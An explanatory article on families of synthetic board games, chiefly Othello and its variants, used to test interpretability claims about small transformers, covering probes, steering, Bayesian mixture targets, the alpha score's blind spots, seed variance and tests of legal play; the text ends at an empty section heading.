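# Families of synthetic games as tests of interpretability claims: how they are designed and what can mislead

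## Why researchers train networks on invented board games

A game suite is a set of related synthetic games that researchers use to train small neural networks and test claims about what those networks compute. The games differ in known ways that the researchers choose. Two games may share a board but have different capture rules, or share rules but use different names for the moves. These studies belong to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a network's output from its internal workings. Researchers in this field usually have little to check their claims against. Nobody can write down the process that produced all of a large language model's training text, so it is hard to test a claim that the model keeps a record of where each character in a story is standing. For a board game, a short program can compute the exact position and every legal move after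 any list of moves, so researchers can test a claim about a network trained on that game and may find it plainly wrong.

Most of these studies start from Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose it for *Emergent World Representations* because its rules and positions are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games for a network to memorise. They built on work by Toshniwal and colleagues, who had trained language models on lists of chess moves. Those models' predictions suggested that they tracked the board, but Toshniwal's group did not look for a representation of the board inside the models.

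### From a board to a list of tokens

Othello players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an eight-by-eight board. Li and colleagues label each square with a letter for its row and a number for its column. The game starts with discs on the four central squares, Black's on D4 and E5 and White's on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. Each move must trap a straight line of one or more opposing discs between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, which the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* calls outflanking. The line may run along a row, a column or a diagonal, and all the trapped discs turn over. A player who cannot outflank any discs forfeits the turn, and whoever has more discs showing at the end wins.

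If Black opens at E3, the white disc on E4 lies between black discs on E3 and E5, so it turns black. White answers at D3, which traps D4 between D3 and D5, and D4 turns white. If Black then plays C5, D5 lies between C5 and E5, and D4 lies on the diagonal between C5 and E3, so both turn black. D4 has changed from black to white and back in three moves, although neither player has placed a disc there during those moves.

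A network receives the game E3, D3, C5 as the numbers 33, 27, 21. Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 squares open to play its own token, the basic symbol that a language model takes in and puts out, and numbered the tokens in reading order, skipping the four central squares. The list contains no colours or captures, and nothing in it indicates that the squares for tokens 27 and 33 touch. D4 is full from the start and has no token, so anything a network encodes about D4's colour has to come from the order of moves on other squares.

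### The network, and two ways of examining it

The network in these studies is a small transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models. Its only input is a prefix, meaning the moves played so far, and it assigns each token a probability of being the next move. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the move that actually followed more probable, without giving the network the rules of the game.

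At every position in the list the network holds a vector, here of 512 numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts as a learned code for the token at that position. Each of the eight layers then adds to it twice:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_{h} \text{Att}_h(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention heads, written Att, bring in information from earlier positions. The MLP, itself a small network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the latest move into scores for possible next moves, so that vector must by then contain whatever the network has computed about the prefix.

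A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the contents of E4, from these vectors while the network stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one score for each possible content of the square, so each content corresponds to a single direction in the 512-dimensional space. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer in between and can read more complicated encodings. High accuracy on new games shows that the information is present, but the network's later layers may not use it. To test whether they do, researchers change the vector so that it encodes a different board, run the remaining layers, and check whether the predicted moves become the legal moves of the altered board.

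### The two founding experiments

Li and colleagues trained their network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. On held-out games, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of human championship games erred 5.17 per cent of the time. Memorised games could not explain the low error rate, because it was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained the network again.

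Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty, using the true position as the target. Linear probes did badly, with error rates above 20 per cent at every layer, not far below the roughly 27 per cent they scored on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reached 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer, compared with near 26 per cent on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the network had built a nonlinear representation of the board.

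To find out whether the network used this record, they edited it. Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts weights by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce an error. Here they held the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation vector $x$ instead, until the probe's reading matched a target board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single square:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

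Here $p$ is the probe, $\mathcal{L}$ the mismatch between its reading and $B'$, and $\alpha$ the step size. Editing one layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers draw again on vectors that still encode the old board, so the researchers repeated the edit from a middle layer up to the last. They then took the network's top $N$ moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted wrong inclusions and omissions. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 for the unedited predictions. In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. I think these impossible boards are the better evidence, since no training game contained them.

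Melanie Mitchell (2025) recalls in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the result did not impress her at first, because a nonlinear probe can itself learn complex functions. If the activations held only a compressed copy of the move list, a strong enough probe could decode the moves and work out the board without the network having done so. The edits and the poor scores on the untrained network weaken this objection, but a simpler probe would address it more directly.

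Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found one by changing the labels. They took the same trained network and asked linear probes to sort squares into mine, theirs and empty, relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black, white and empty. Accuracy at the best layer rose from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent. The opening from earlier shows how different the two codings are:

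| After the move | D4 by colour | D4 for the player to move | E5 by colour | E5 for the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black E3 | black | theirs | black | theirs |
| White D3 | white | theirs | black | mine |
| Black C5 | black | theirs | black | theirs |

D4 changes colour twice but keeps the same relative label, while E5 never changes colour and its relative label alternates. If the network encodes the relative label along one direction, that direction means "black" on one turn and "white" on the next, so no single linear readout of colour can work for both. (Mitchell attaches "mine" to the player who has just moved, which swaps the two names and changes nothing else.) The relative coding also suits the task because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, finding the legal moves requires knowing only which discs belong to the mover and which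 to the opponent. The same study found that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer network, so a high probe score may not require much depth.

Because each label had a direction, Nanda and colleagues could edit the network's representation of the board simply by adding the "mine", "theirs" or "empty" direction for a square to the residual stream at each layer, an intervention now known as steering. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. Erasing a disc, which no move in Othello does, left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 with no edit.

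Nanda and colleagues also found that linear probes could read which discs had just been flipped. Subtracting that direction for a flipped disc moved the predictions towards the board without the flip, though less cleanly, with 0.49 errors against 1.69. From about move 30 onwards, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Steering still worked in those late positions, with 0.11 errors, so the board record still mattered. They suggest that the network has several ways to find legal moves, and that some of these don't need the whole board late in the game, when few squares are empty.

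### What "world model" means here

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) defines the hypothesis as the claim that language models trained on Othello moves can learn a relevant model of the game, including the layout of the board. Much of the argument over this claim arises because "world model" has two meanings.

In interpretability, a world model is an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of whatever process generated the data. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, a study of networks trained on several Othello-like games, adopt this sense, and the rest of the discussion here follows them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give it a mathematical form:

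$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

For Othello, $\alpha$ writes a game down as a list of moves, $f_1$ is the part of the network that turns the list into activations, $g$ is the probe, and $\varphi$ reads the contents of the squares straight from the real game. The equation holds when the board recovered by the probe matches the one given by $\varphi$. This alone is too easy to satisfy, because an elaborate enough $g$ could compute the board itself, so the definition also requires $g$ to be simple, for instance linear. The model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers the board from the input itself. In Othello, this rules out a record of occupied squares, because whether a square is occupied follows linearly from which tokens have appeared, but a record of who owns each disc can qualify.

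Under this definition, a program can give correct output without having a model of the game. For example, it could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see little use in saying that such a program has a model.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting, a world model is a forward simulator that lets the agent try out moves before making them. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes the core of a world model as predicting the next state from a current state and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) writes the environment's dynamics, which a world model in this sense has to capture, as $P^*(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of each next state given the current state and the chosen action. An Othello simulator would take any board and a move, such as D3, and return the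 resulting board. The founding experiments showed that Othello-GPT's activations encode the current board for the current prefix and that later computation depends on it, but they did not show that the network can simulate moves in this way.

The representational sense also leaves open how the network computes the board state. Mitchell describes a 2024 report by student researchers who found neurons that implement narrow local rules, such as one that updates three particular squares when A4 has just been played and two of its neighbours are occupied. They conjectured that Othello-GPT adds up many such rules and has no compact algorithm for flipping discs. If they are right, the network still has a world model in this sense, but there is less reason to expect it to handle a changed board or rule.

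### What a single game cannot decide

Token 33 stood for E3 in all 20 million training games. The direction a probe finds for "E3 holds one of my pieces" may therefore represent a place on the board, regardless of its token, or it may only track token 33 and the tokens that tend to accompany it. Researchers can't tell which from a network trained on one vocabulary. A relabelled game makes it possible to separate the two, because it has the same rules and matches the original move for move but uses different tokens. A network trained on both games could use one board representation for both or learn a separate one for each.

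Training a network on a mixture of Othello and a rule variant can test how it handles two possible boards at once. In one possible variant, outflanked discs leave the board instead of turning over. The opening E3, D3 is legal in both games, so the network can't tell from these moves which one is being played. In Othello, E4 is now black and D4 white, and Black can reply at C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. In the variant, both squares are empty, and Black can reply only at C3 or C5. The network has to give some probability to C4, and the right amount depends on both boards. It might keep two complete boards, keep one with corrections for the squares where the games differ, or commit to one game early and lose track of the other. Training on Othello alone can't show which it would do, because each sequence of moves then leads to only one board.

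In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) studied the role of tokens by keeping Othello's rules and translating its games into several invented vocabularies. Training a network on these vocabularies together did not reliably produce one shared representation of the board, but the representations aligned better when the vocabularies shared a few tokens.

To study how networks handle different rules, Chawla and colleagues trained single networks on pairs of games in which the same moves can lead to different boards. They also included a relabelled Othello. They report that the networks largely use one board representation for both games and handle the conflicts through a small, separate part of the computation.

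## Specifying a game and computing the correct prediction

Suppose a network trains on Othello and the variant that removes outflanked discs, with half the games from each and all moves chosen at random. After the opening E3, D3, the correct probability for C4, which is legal only in Othello, is exactly 8 per cent. Calculating this probability requires a full specification of both games and a rule for weighing one against the other. Chawla and colleagues provide the specifications and the rule for MetaOthello, and their formulas work for any games that a short program can play.

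### The parts of a game

In MetaOthello a game is a triplet, $g = (B_0, V, U)$. $B_0$ is the starting board. The legality rule $V$ takes a board and returns the set of legal next moves. The update rule $U$ takes a move and a board and returns the board that results. A program plays a game by starting from $B_0$ and repeating two steps, choosing a move that $V$ permits and applying $U$ to it:

$$m_k \in V(B_{k-1}), \qquad B_k = U(m_k, B_{k-1})$$

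Each of the board's 64 squares is black, white or empty, and there are 65 possible moves, one for each square and one for passing. The four central squares need moves, unlike in Othello, because a variant may begin with them empty or clear them during play.

Strictly, both rules also depend on whose turn it is, which can be determined from the number of moves played but not from the board alone. A pass counts as a move, so the player who opened the game moves next whenever that number is even.

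Since a network receives tokens and not moves, there is a fourth part, the syntax map $\phi_g$, which matches each token to one square. Two games can share a triplet and differ only in this map. Each part allows a different experiment:

| Part that differs | What differs after the same moves on the board | What researchers can study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting board $B_0$ | the board, even before the first move | whether a network keeps two starting positions apart |
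| Legality rule $V$ | only the list of legal next moves | whether a network can apply two rules to one board |
| Update rule $U$ | the contents of some squares, and through them later legal moves | how a network handles two boards for one prefix |
| Syntax map $\phi_g$ | only the names of the moves | whether the board representation depends on the tokens |

The second row is easy to get wrong when designing a suite. If two games have the same starting board and update rule, any prefix that is legal in both leads to the same board, however much their legality rules differ. Researchers who want conflicting squares (squares whose contents differ between the games after the same prefix) therefore have to change $B_0$ or $U$. A looser legality rule also needs an update rule that covers the newly legal moves, such as placing a disc where it traps nothing.

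In MetaOthello, the NoMidFlip variant changes only $U$, flipping just the two end discs of a trapped line. DelFlank, which deletes trapped discs, changes $B_0$, $V$ and $U$ together, and Iago is a relabelled Othello. No variant changes $V$ or $B_0$ alone, so when a network treats DelFlank differently from NoMidFlip, the suite can't show which of the three changes is responsible.

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, separated two of the parts by crossing two legality rules with two update rules. The legality rule was either Othello's own or one that only requires a neighbouring disc of the mover's colour, and the update rule either flipped discs or did not. Comparing the four games shows the effect of each rule with the other held fixed. But they trained a separate network on each game, so no network had to handle more than one.

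### The probability of each game

Suppose a program generates the training games by choosing each move at random, with equal probability, from the legal ones. (Games by human experts would need a different likelihood.) If $n_k(g)$ is the number of legal moves in game $g$ just before move $k$, the probability that $g$ produces a given prefix $s$ of $t$ moves is

$$P(s \mid g) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{1}{n_k(g)}$$

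provided that every move in $s$ is legal in $g$. If any move is illegal, the probability is zero. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the prefix came from $g$:

$$P(g \mid s) = \frac{P(g)\,P(s \mid g)}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\,P(s \mid g')}$$

Here $P(g)$ is the share of training games that come from $g$, which is one half for each game in MetaOthello's mixtures.

Take two invented games, A and B, and a prefix of three moves that is legal in both. Before those moves, A had 4, 3 and 4 legal moves, and B had 4, 3 and 5. The prefix has probability 1/48 in A and 1/60 in B. Because the two games are equally common in training, the prior cancels, and A has probability

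$$\frac{1/48}{1/48 + 1/60} = \frac{5}{9}$$

which leaves 4/9 for B. The first two moves carry no information about which game it is, because both games had the same number of legal moves each time. The third does, because A had fewer alternatives to the move that was actually played.

Each move that is legal in both games multiplies the odds in favour of A by the number of legal moves in B divided by the number in A. If B always has twice as many legal moves as A, ten such moves put the odds at 1,024 to 1 for A. A prefix that is legal in both games can therefore leave almost no doubt about which game it came from.

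The same effect appears outside games. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) studies transformers trained on Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, called the order. The order varies between sequences, and the network has to infer it. The best prediction is again a mixture of the predictions for each order, weighted by how probable that order is given the sequence so far. These weights explain why a transformer can favour the simplest order that fits a short sequence, then switch to a higher order once a longer sequence supports it.

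### The mixture that the network should predict

To predict the next move $x$, take the probability of $x$ in each game and weight it by the probability of that game:

$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[x \in V(s,g)]}{|V(s,g)|}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if $x$ is legal in $g$ after the prefix and zero otherwise, and $|V(s,g)|$ is the number of legal moves.

Suppose that A now allows the moves a, b, c and d, while B allows a, b, e, f and g. Move a is legal in both games, so it receives a contribution from each:

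$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{5}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{4} + \frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{5} = \frac{25}{180} + \frac{16}{180} = \frac{41}{180}$$

Move b gets the same probability. Moves c and d are legal only in A and get 25/180 each, while e, f and g are legal only in B and get 16/180 each. The seven probabilities add up to one.

The same method gives the probability of C4. Othello has 4 legal moves at the start and 3 after E3. The variant that removes discs also has 4 at the start but only 2 after E3, because White can reach F3 only by trapping the disc on E4, which is no longer there. The prefix E3, D3 therefore has probability 1/12 in Othello and 1/8 in the variant, so the probability that the game is Othello is 2/5. Black now has five legal moves in Othello and two in the variant. C2, C4 and C6 are legal only in Othello, so each has probability 2/5 × 1/5, or 8 per cent. C3 and C5 are legal in both games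 and have probability 38 per cent each.

Training pushes a network towards exactly this mixture. The training loss is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln Q(x)$, where $Q(x)$ is the probability that the network gave to the move that followed. It splits into two terms:

$$-\sum_x P(x)\ln Q(x) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

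The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable the next move is and does not depend on the network. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and positive otherwise, so only the mixture achieves the lowest possible loss.

Real networks can get close to such a target. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on an equal mixture of three families of Markov chains, without labels for the families, and compared them with the optimal Bayesian prediction. After four symbols, the two-layer networks' predictions were 0.0197 and 0.0190 bits per symbol worse than optimal in two training runs. The four-layer networks' predictions were 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits worse.

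In a simpler experiment, Feder and Urbanke tested whether a network learns how common each source is. They trained one network on coins that land heads 20 or 80 per cent of the time, with both kinds equally common, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 100 per cent. On new sequences from the 20 and 80 per cent coins, the first network saved 2.293 bits over 256 predictions compared with the second. The Bayesian calculation gives a saving of 2.290 bits.

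MetaOthello has no counterpart to this test because all its mixtures are half and half. An uneven mixture would make one possible. With nine training games from A for every one from B, the probability of A after the invented prefix would rise from 5/9 to 45/49, and the correct next-move probabilities would change accordingly.

A network's output could match the mixture without any quantity inside the network corresponding to $P(g \mid s)$, just as a network could play legal moves without a full record of the board. Researchers have to look for such a quantity in the activations, and the formula gives the exact value to look for after every prefix.

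### Why raw loss misleads, and what the alpha score corrects

When a single game has $n$ equally likely legal moves, the entropy term is $\ln n$, and no network can have a lower average loss. A loss of 2.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) is close to perfect with seven legal moves and very poor with only one. Comparing raw losses across games therefore mixes up how well the networks predict with how many choices the players have.

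The four networks of Brodjian and colleagues show how much this can matter. Because their program also picks moves uniformly, they could compute the lowest possible loss exactly. The typical number of legal moves in this table is a geometric mean, which follows from that minimum:

| Game | Typical number of legal moves | Lowest possible loss | Network's loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello placement, no flips | 5.4 | 1.679 | 1.680 | 0.001 |
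| Standard Othello | 7.5 | 2.011 | 2.029 | 0.018 |
| Neighbour placement, flips | 9.9 | 2.295 | 2.301 | 0.005 |
| Neighbour placement, no flips | 11.4 | 2.433 | 2.435 | 0.002 |

The standard Othello network has the second-lowest raw loss of the four networks but the highest excess loss, more than three times that of the next worst. The network with the highest raw loss predicts almost optimally.

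Chawla and colleagues correct for this with what they call the alpha score. It divides the network's divergence from the correct prediction by the divergence of a random guesser, $R$, which gives all 65 moves the same probability:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, R)}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. A network that gives very little probability to moves that are actually likely can score below 0. The entropy term no longer appears in the formula. $P$ can be the prediction for one game or the mixture for two. Brodjian and colleagues score their board probes with a similar formula, one minus an error divided by a baseline's error, which they take from Allan Murphy's 1988 paper on weather forecasting.

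The correction is incomplete because the denominator still depends on the number of legal moves, $n$. For a single game it equals $\ln(65/n)$, which is 2.79 with 4 legal moves and 1.18 with 20. An excess loss of 0.05 nats therefore lowers a network's alpha by 0.018 with 4 legal moves and by 0.042 with 20. Small differences in alpha between games with very different numbers of legal moves are hard to interpret unless researchers also report the excess loss.

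### What a high alpha score can hide

Alpha also gives a lot of credit for the easiest part of the task. Suppose a network faces the invented prefix and spreads its probability equally over the seven moves that are legal in A or B. It has ignored which game is likelier, and it has also ignored that a and b are legal in both. Its divergence from the correct mixture is 0.078 nats, while the random guesser's is 2.307, so it scores

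$$1 - \frac{0.078}{2.307} \approx 0.966$$

The random guesser gives 58 of its 65 equal shares to moves that neither game permits. Compared with that, any network that sticks to the seven legal moves and gives each a reasonable share looks good. (The appendix to MetaOthello describes the guesser as uniform over the vocabulary, which has 66 tokens because it includes one for padding. This would change the score only in the fourth decimal place.)

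A subtler mistake is harder still to detect. Suppose a network knows the legal moves of both games but always gives each game a weight of one half, whatever the earlier moves were:

| | Correct mixture | Equal over seven moves | Games always weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b (both games) | 0.228 each | 0.143 each | 0.225 each |
| c, d (A only) | 0.139 each | 0.143 each | 0.125 each |
| e, f, g (B only) | 0.089 each | 0.143 each | 0.100 each |
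| Alpha score | 1 | 0.966 | 0.9985 |

This network has not learned to tell the games apart at all, yet it scores 0.9985. The score is so high in this invented case because 5/9 is close to one half. If the earlier moves had made A 95 per cent likely, the same network would score about 0.89. Alpha therefore penalises a failure to identify the game when the evidence is strong, but hardly does so when the prefix is ambiguous. Ambiguous prefixes matter most for studying how a network handles two games.

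Chawla and colleagues suggest that one of the two games could replace the random guesser as the baseline. This fails whenever the other game allows a move that the baseline game forbids. In the invented example, A gives e zero probability, so the baseline's divergence is infinite and every network with a finite divergence scores exactly 1.

There are two better options. One is to report the divergence itself on ambiguous prefixes, without dividing by anything, as Feder and Urbanke do. The network that treats all seven moves alike has an error of 0.11 bits, more than five times the largest gap they measured in their two-layer networks after four symbols. The other option is to take only the moves that are legal in exactly one game and compute the share of their probability that goes to A's moves. The correct share is 0.51. The network that treats all seven moves alike gives 0.40, and the one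 that always weights the games equally gives 0.45.

### The training recipe and the scores

Like Othello-GPT, MetaOthello's networks have 8 layers and use 512-dimensional vectors. Each layer has 8 attention heads. The networks take in up to 59 tokens, enough to predict the last move of a 60-move game. Chawla and colleagues trained each single-game network on 20 million random games and each two-game network on 40 million, half from each game. Each network went through its training set 250 times, in batches of 4,096 games.

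Under this recipe, a two-game network sees as many examples of each game as a single-game network does, but it receives twice as many weight updates in total, about 2.4 million rather than 1.2 million. Keeping the data per game fixed is sensible for testing how much adding a second game worsens performance on the first, though the extra updates may hide part of the effect.

The table gives the average alpha score on each game, for a network trained on that game alone and for networks that also trained on a second game:

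| Tested on | Alone | With Othello | With NoMidFlip | With DelFlank | With Iago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 0.995 | – | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| NoMidFlip | 0.988 | 0.983 | – | 0.984 | – |
| DelFlank | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.996 | – | – |
| Iago | 0.994 | 0.991 | – | – | – |

All twelve scores lie between 0.983 and 0.997, with confidence intervals of ±0.001 to ±0.004. Chawla and colleagues describe this as near-optimal prediction, which is true on average. But an average alone can't rule out worse predictions on some positions. A network would also average 0.983 if it predicted half of all positions perfectly and scored 0.966 on the other half, as in the invented case where it ignored which game was likelier.

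In the table, the network trained only on NoMidFlip falls 0.012 short of a perfect score. It has no second game to confuse it, so most of the shortfall in the mixed networks must have another cause. Adding Othello lowers the NoMidFlip score by 0.005, and adding DelFlank lowers it by 0.004. Othello and NoMidFlip share many long prefixes, while a DelFlank game is usually recognizable within a few moves. If the extra loss came mainly from misjudging which game was being played, Othello should therefore lower the score much more than DelFlank does. The similar drops suggest that the extra loss comes mainly from having two sets of rules to learn. This is only weak evidence, because misjudging the game has little effect on the score.

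### One training run per network

Chawla and colleagues trained each network once, citing limited computing resources. They used the same random seed for every network, the number that fixes random choices in training such as the starting weights. Two networks trained with different seeds can reach nearly the same loss but differ internally. The confidence intervals in the score table cannot include this variation. Testing on more games would narrow the intervals but would not show what a second training run would produce.

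Other work suggests which results a second run might change. Brodjian and colleagues trained networks from three seeds on each of their games. The scores of their board probes varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.004 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also edited activations to flip a disc, and rated the resulting predictions from −1 (matching the original board) to +1 (matching the edited board). The standard deviation of these ratings was at most 0.034 for editing methods that worked, but could be much larger for methods that failed, one of which had a standard deviation of 0.42. Part of that spread arose because the researchers chose the best settings separately for each seed, but the standard deviation was still 0.32 when the settings were held fixed.

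If MetaOthello's networks behave similarly, retraining them would probably produce similar probe accuracies and successful board edits, but a single failed edit would be weaker evidence. The small differences in the score table are more doubtful. In Feder and Urbanke's mixture experiment, one four-layer run was twice as far from the optimum as the other. Doubling the distance from 1 would lower an alpha score from 0.995 to 0.990, a change as large as the biggest drop that mixing caused in MetaOthello.

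Claims about where in a network something happens are the most vulnerable to differences between training runs. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how networks develop during training, points out that researchers who find a circuit in one language model usually don't know whether it exists under another seed. It cites Rivière and Trott's finding that the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing the senses of a word are in different layers in different runs. MetaOthello's account of how a network chooses between two games identifies particular layers and one particular head. In another run, the same mechanism might be elsewhere, or the network might solve the problem differently.

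Outsiders can't check this for most large language models because their developers release a single version, as *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges. The exceptions are small research models such as Pythia-14M, for which *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) repeated its analysis of attention heads on nine seeds, at 154 points in each training run.

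The only obstacle to training game networks from several seeds is the compute required, and Chawla and colleagues could reduce it. They trained every network for 250 passes for consistency, but report that the networks converged well before the end. If 50 passes are enough, training five seeds would take no more compute than training one does now. Anyone can test this for most of the suite, because they have released checkpoints of seven of the networks after 1, 5, 50, 150 and 250 passes.

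## Choosing the training games and testing legal play

The exact next-move probabilities worked out so far hold only if players choose at random among their legal moves. Champions don't, so a network trained on their games has to predict which moves good players prefer, and it can do that well without learning exactly which moves the rules permit.

Mistaking an illegal move for a legal one raises the training loss much more on random games than on skilled ones. Suppose a player has eight legal moves and chooses at random. A network that gives equal probability to those eight moves and one illegal move raises its loss by ln(9/8), or 0.118 nats. Now suppose that strong players almost always choose one of two good moves, and that the network gives the illegal move the same 0.1 per cent probability that it gives a legal blunder. This raises the loss by only 0.001 nats. Training on skilled games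 therefore does little to teach a network to separate illegal moves from bad ones. Skilled games also contain fewer kinds of position, because strong players avoid most legal moves.

### Why nearly perfect legality can mislead

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, treat a game as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite number of states and a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and token. Illegal moves lead to a reject state with no way out. In Othello, a state is the board together with the player to move, and many move sequences can lead to the same state.

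They prove that if a network's set of possible next moves is exactly right after every legal sequence of moves, the network has recovered the whole game, meaning it can generate all the legal games and no others. A network that is almost always right may still be far from recovering the game. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and always gives every column a probability of 1/7 suggests only legal moves in more than 99 per cent of states.

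Othello has the same problem from the first move. White can reply at C4, C6 or E6 whether Black opens at C5 or D6, although the boards differ. A network could therefore confuse the two openings and still make no mistake on White's move. If White replies at C4 or E6, Black's next legal moves are also the same for both openings. They differ only if White replies at C6, because Black can then play C7 after opening at C5 but not after opening at D6. A test has to look at least two moves ahead to detect the confusion.

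The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, in an automaton with no redundant states, any two different states have some continuation that is legal from one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between states $q_1$ and $q_2$ as the set of continuations that are legal from $q_1$ and become illegal from $q_2$ only at the last move. The sequence C6, C7 is on the boundary between the two openings.

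### Two tests of state, and a detour

The distinction test takes two prefixes, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that lead to different states. It asks how much of the true boundary the network reproduces (recall) and how much of the network's own boundary is correct (precision). Recall is

$$\frac{|T \cap (A_1 \setminus A_2)|}{|T|}$$

where $T$ is the true boundary, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the sets of continuations that the network accepts after $s_1$ and after $s_2$. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a threshold, which Vafa and colleagues set at 1 per cent.

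The compression test takes two prefixes that lead to the same state, such as C5 C6 D6 and D6 C6 C5. Both leave White to move on the same board, with C4 and E6 as the only legal replies, so a network that tracks the board should accept the same continuations after each. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after one prefix and check whether it also accepts them after the other. If it rejects any of them, the pair scores zero.

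Vafa and colleagues ran both tests on the two original Othello-GPT networks, one trained on random games and the other on championship games:

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression scores exaggerate the contrast between the two networks. If 50 moves remain, the test makes up to 1,500 checks on each pair. A network that was inconsistent on one check in 300 would pass less than 1 per cent of the time, if the inconsistencies were independent. The threshold also suits random play, where each of ten legal moves would have a probability of 10 per cent, far above the threshold. A network trained on championship games gives many legal moves probabilities near or below 1 per cent, so a slight change can push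 a move across the threshold. The score of 0.98 is therefore very strong evidence that the network trained on random games is consistent, but a score of zero could come from a network with few inconsistencies or many.

The detour test has no threshold. The network plays out a game by choosing its top-ranked move each time, but with a fixed probability the researchers replace its choice with another legal move. They pick this either at random or by taking the legal move that the network ranked lowest. The table gives the percentage of games in which the network never made an illegal move:

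| Chance of replacing each move | Championship, random replacement | Championship, lowest-ranked | Random games, random replacement | Random games, lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 66 | 70 | 99 | 98 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 97 | 99 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 97 | 96 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 99 | 97 |

When each move has a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, only about 45 per cent of 60-move games contain a replacement. Under random replacement, 34 per cent of the championship network's games failed, so roughly three in four games with a replaced move ended in an illegal move.

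In the top row of the table, the championship network's top-ranked move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time on held-out human games. If it made independent errors at that rate in its own games, only about 4 per cent of those games would be legal throughout, but all of them were. When the network plays its own top-ranked moves, it stays in positions it handles well. A legality score therefore depends heavily on where the earlier moves came from.

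These results don't isolate the effect of skilled play, because the championship training set was also much smaller. A second experiment by Vafa and colleagues is some help in separating the effects of the kind and amount of data. They trained networks on routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes scored 0.10 for compression, and the one trained on 31 million slightly varied routes scored 0.05, so about ten times the data brought no improvement. A network trained on 91 million random walks scored 0.50, and its distinction scores were 0.99 and 1.00, compared with at most 0.37 for the others. The variety of the routes seems to matter more than their number. The random-walk network's compression score rose to a perfect 1.00 when the test looked only one turn ahead.

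*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) introduces the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network learns from new data rather than which moves it already predicts. The probe repeatedly fits the network to small synthetic datasets consistent with a proposed world model, then compares the functions it learns with functions of the true state. This is useful for boards that share the same legal moves. Researchers could fit Othello-GPT to a few examples of some property of the board, such as who owns D6, and see what it predicts after the openings C5 and D6, which allow the same replies. A network that had kept only the legal replies would have no basis for giving different answers.

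### Searching for moves that cause mistakes

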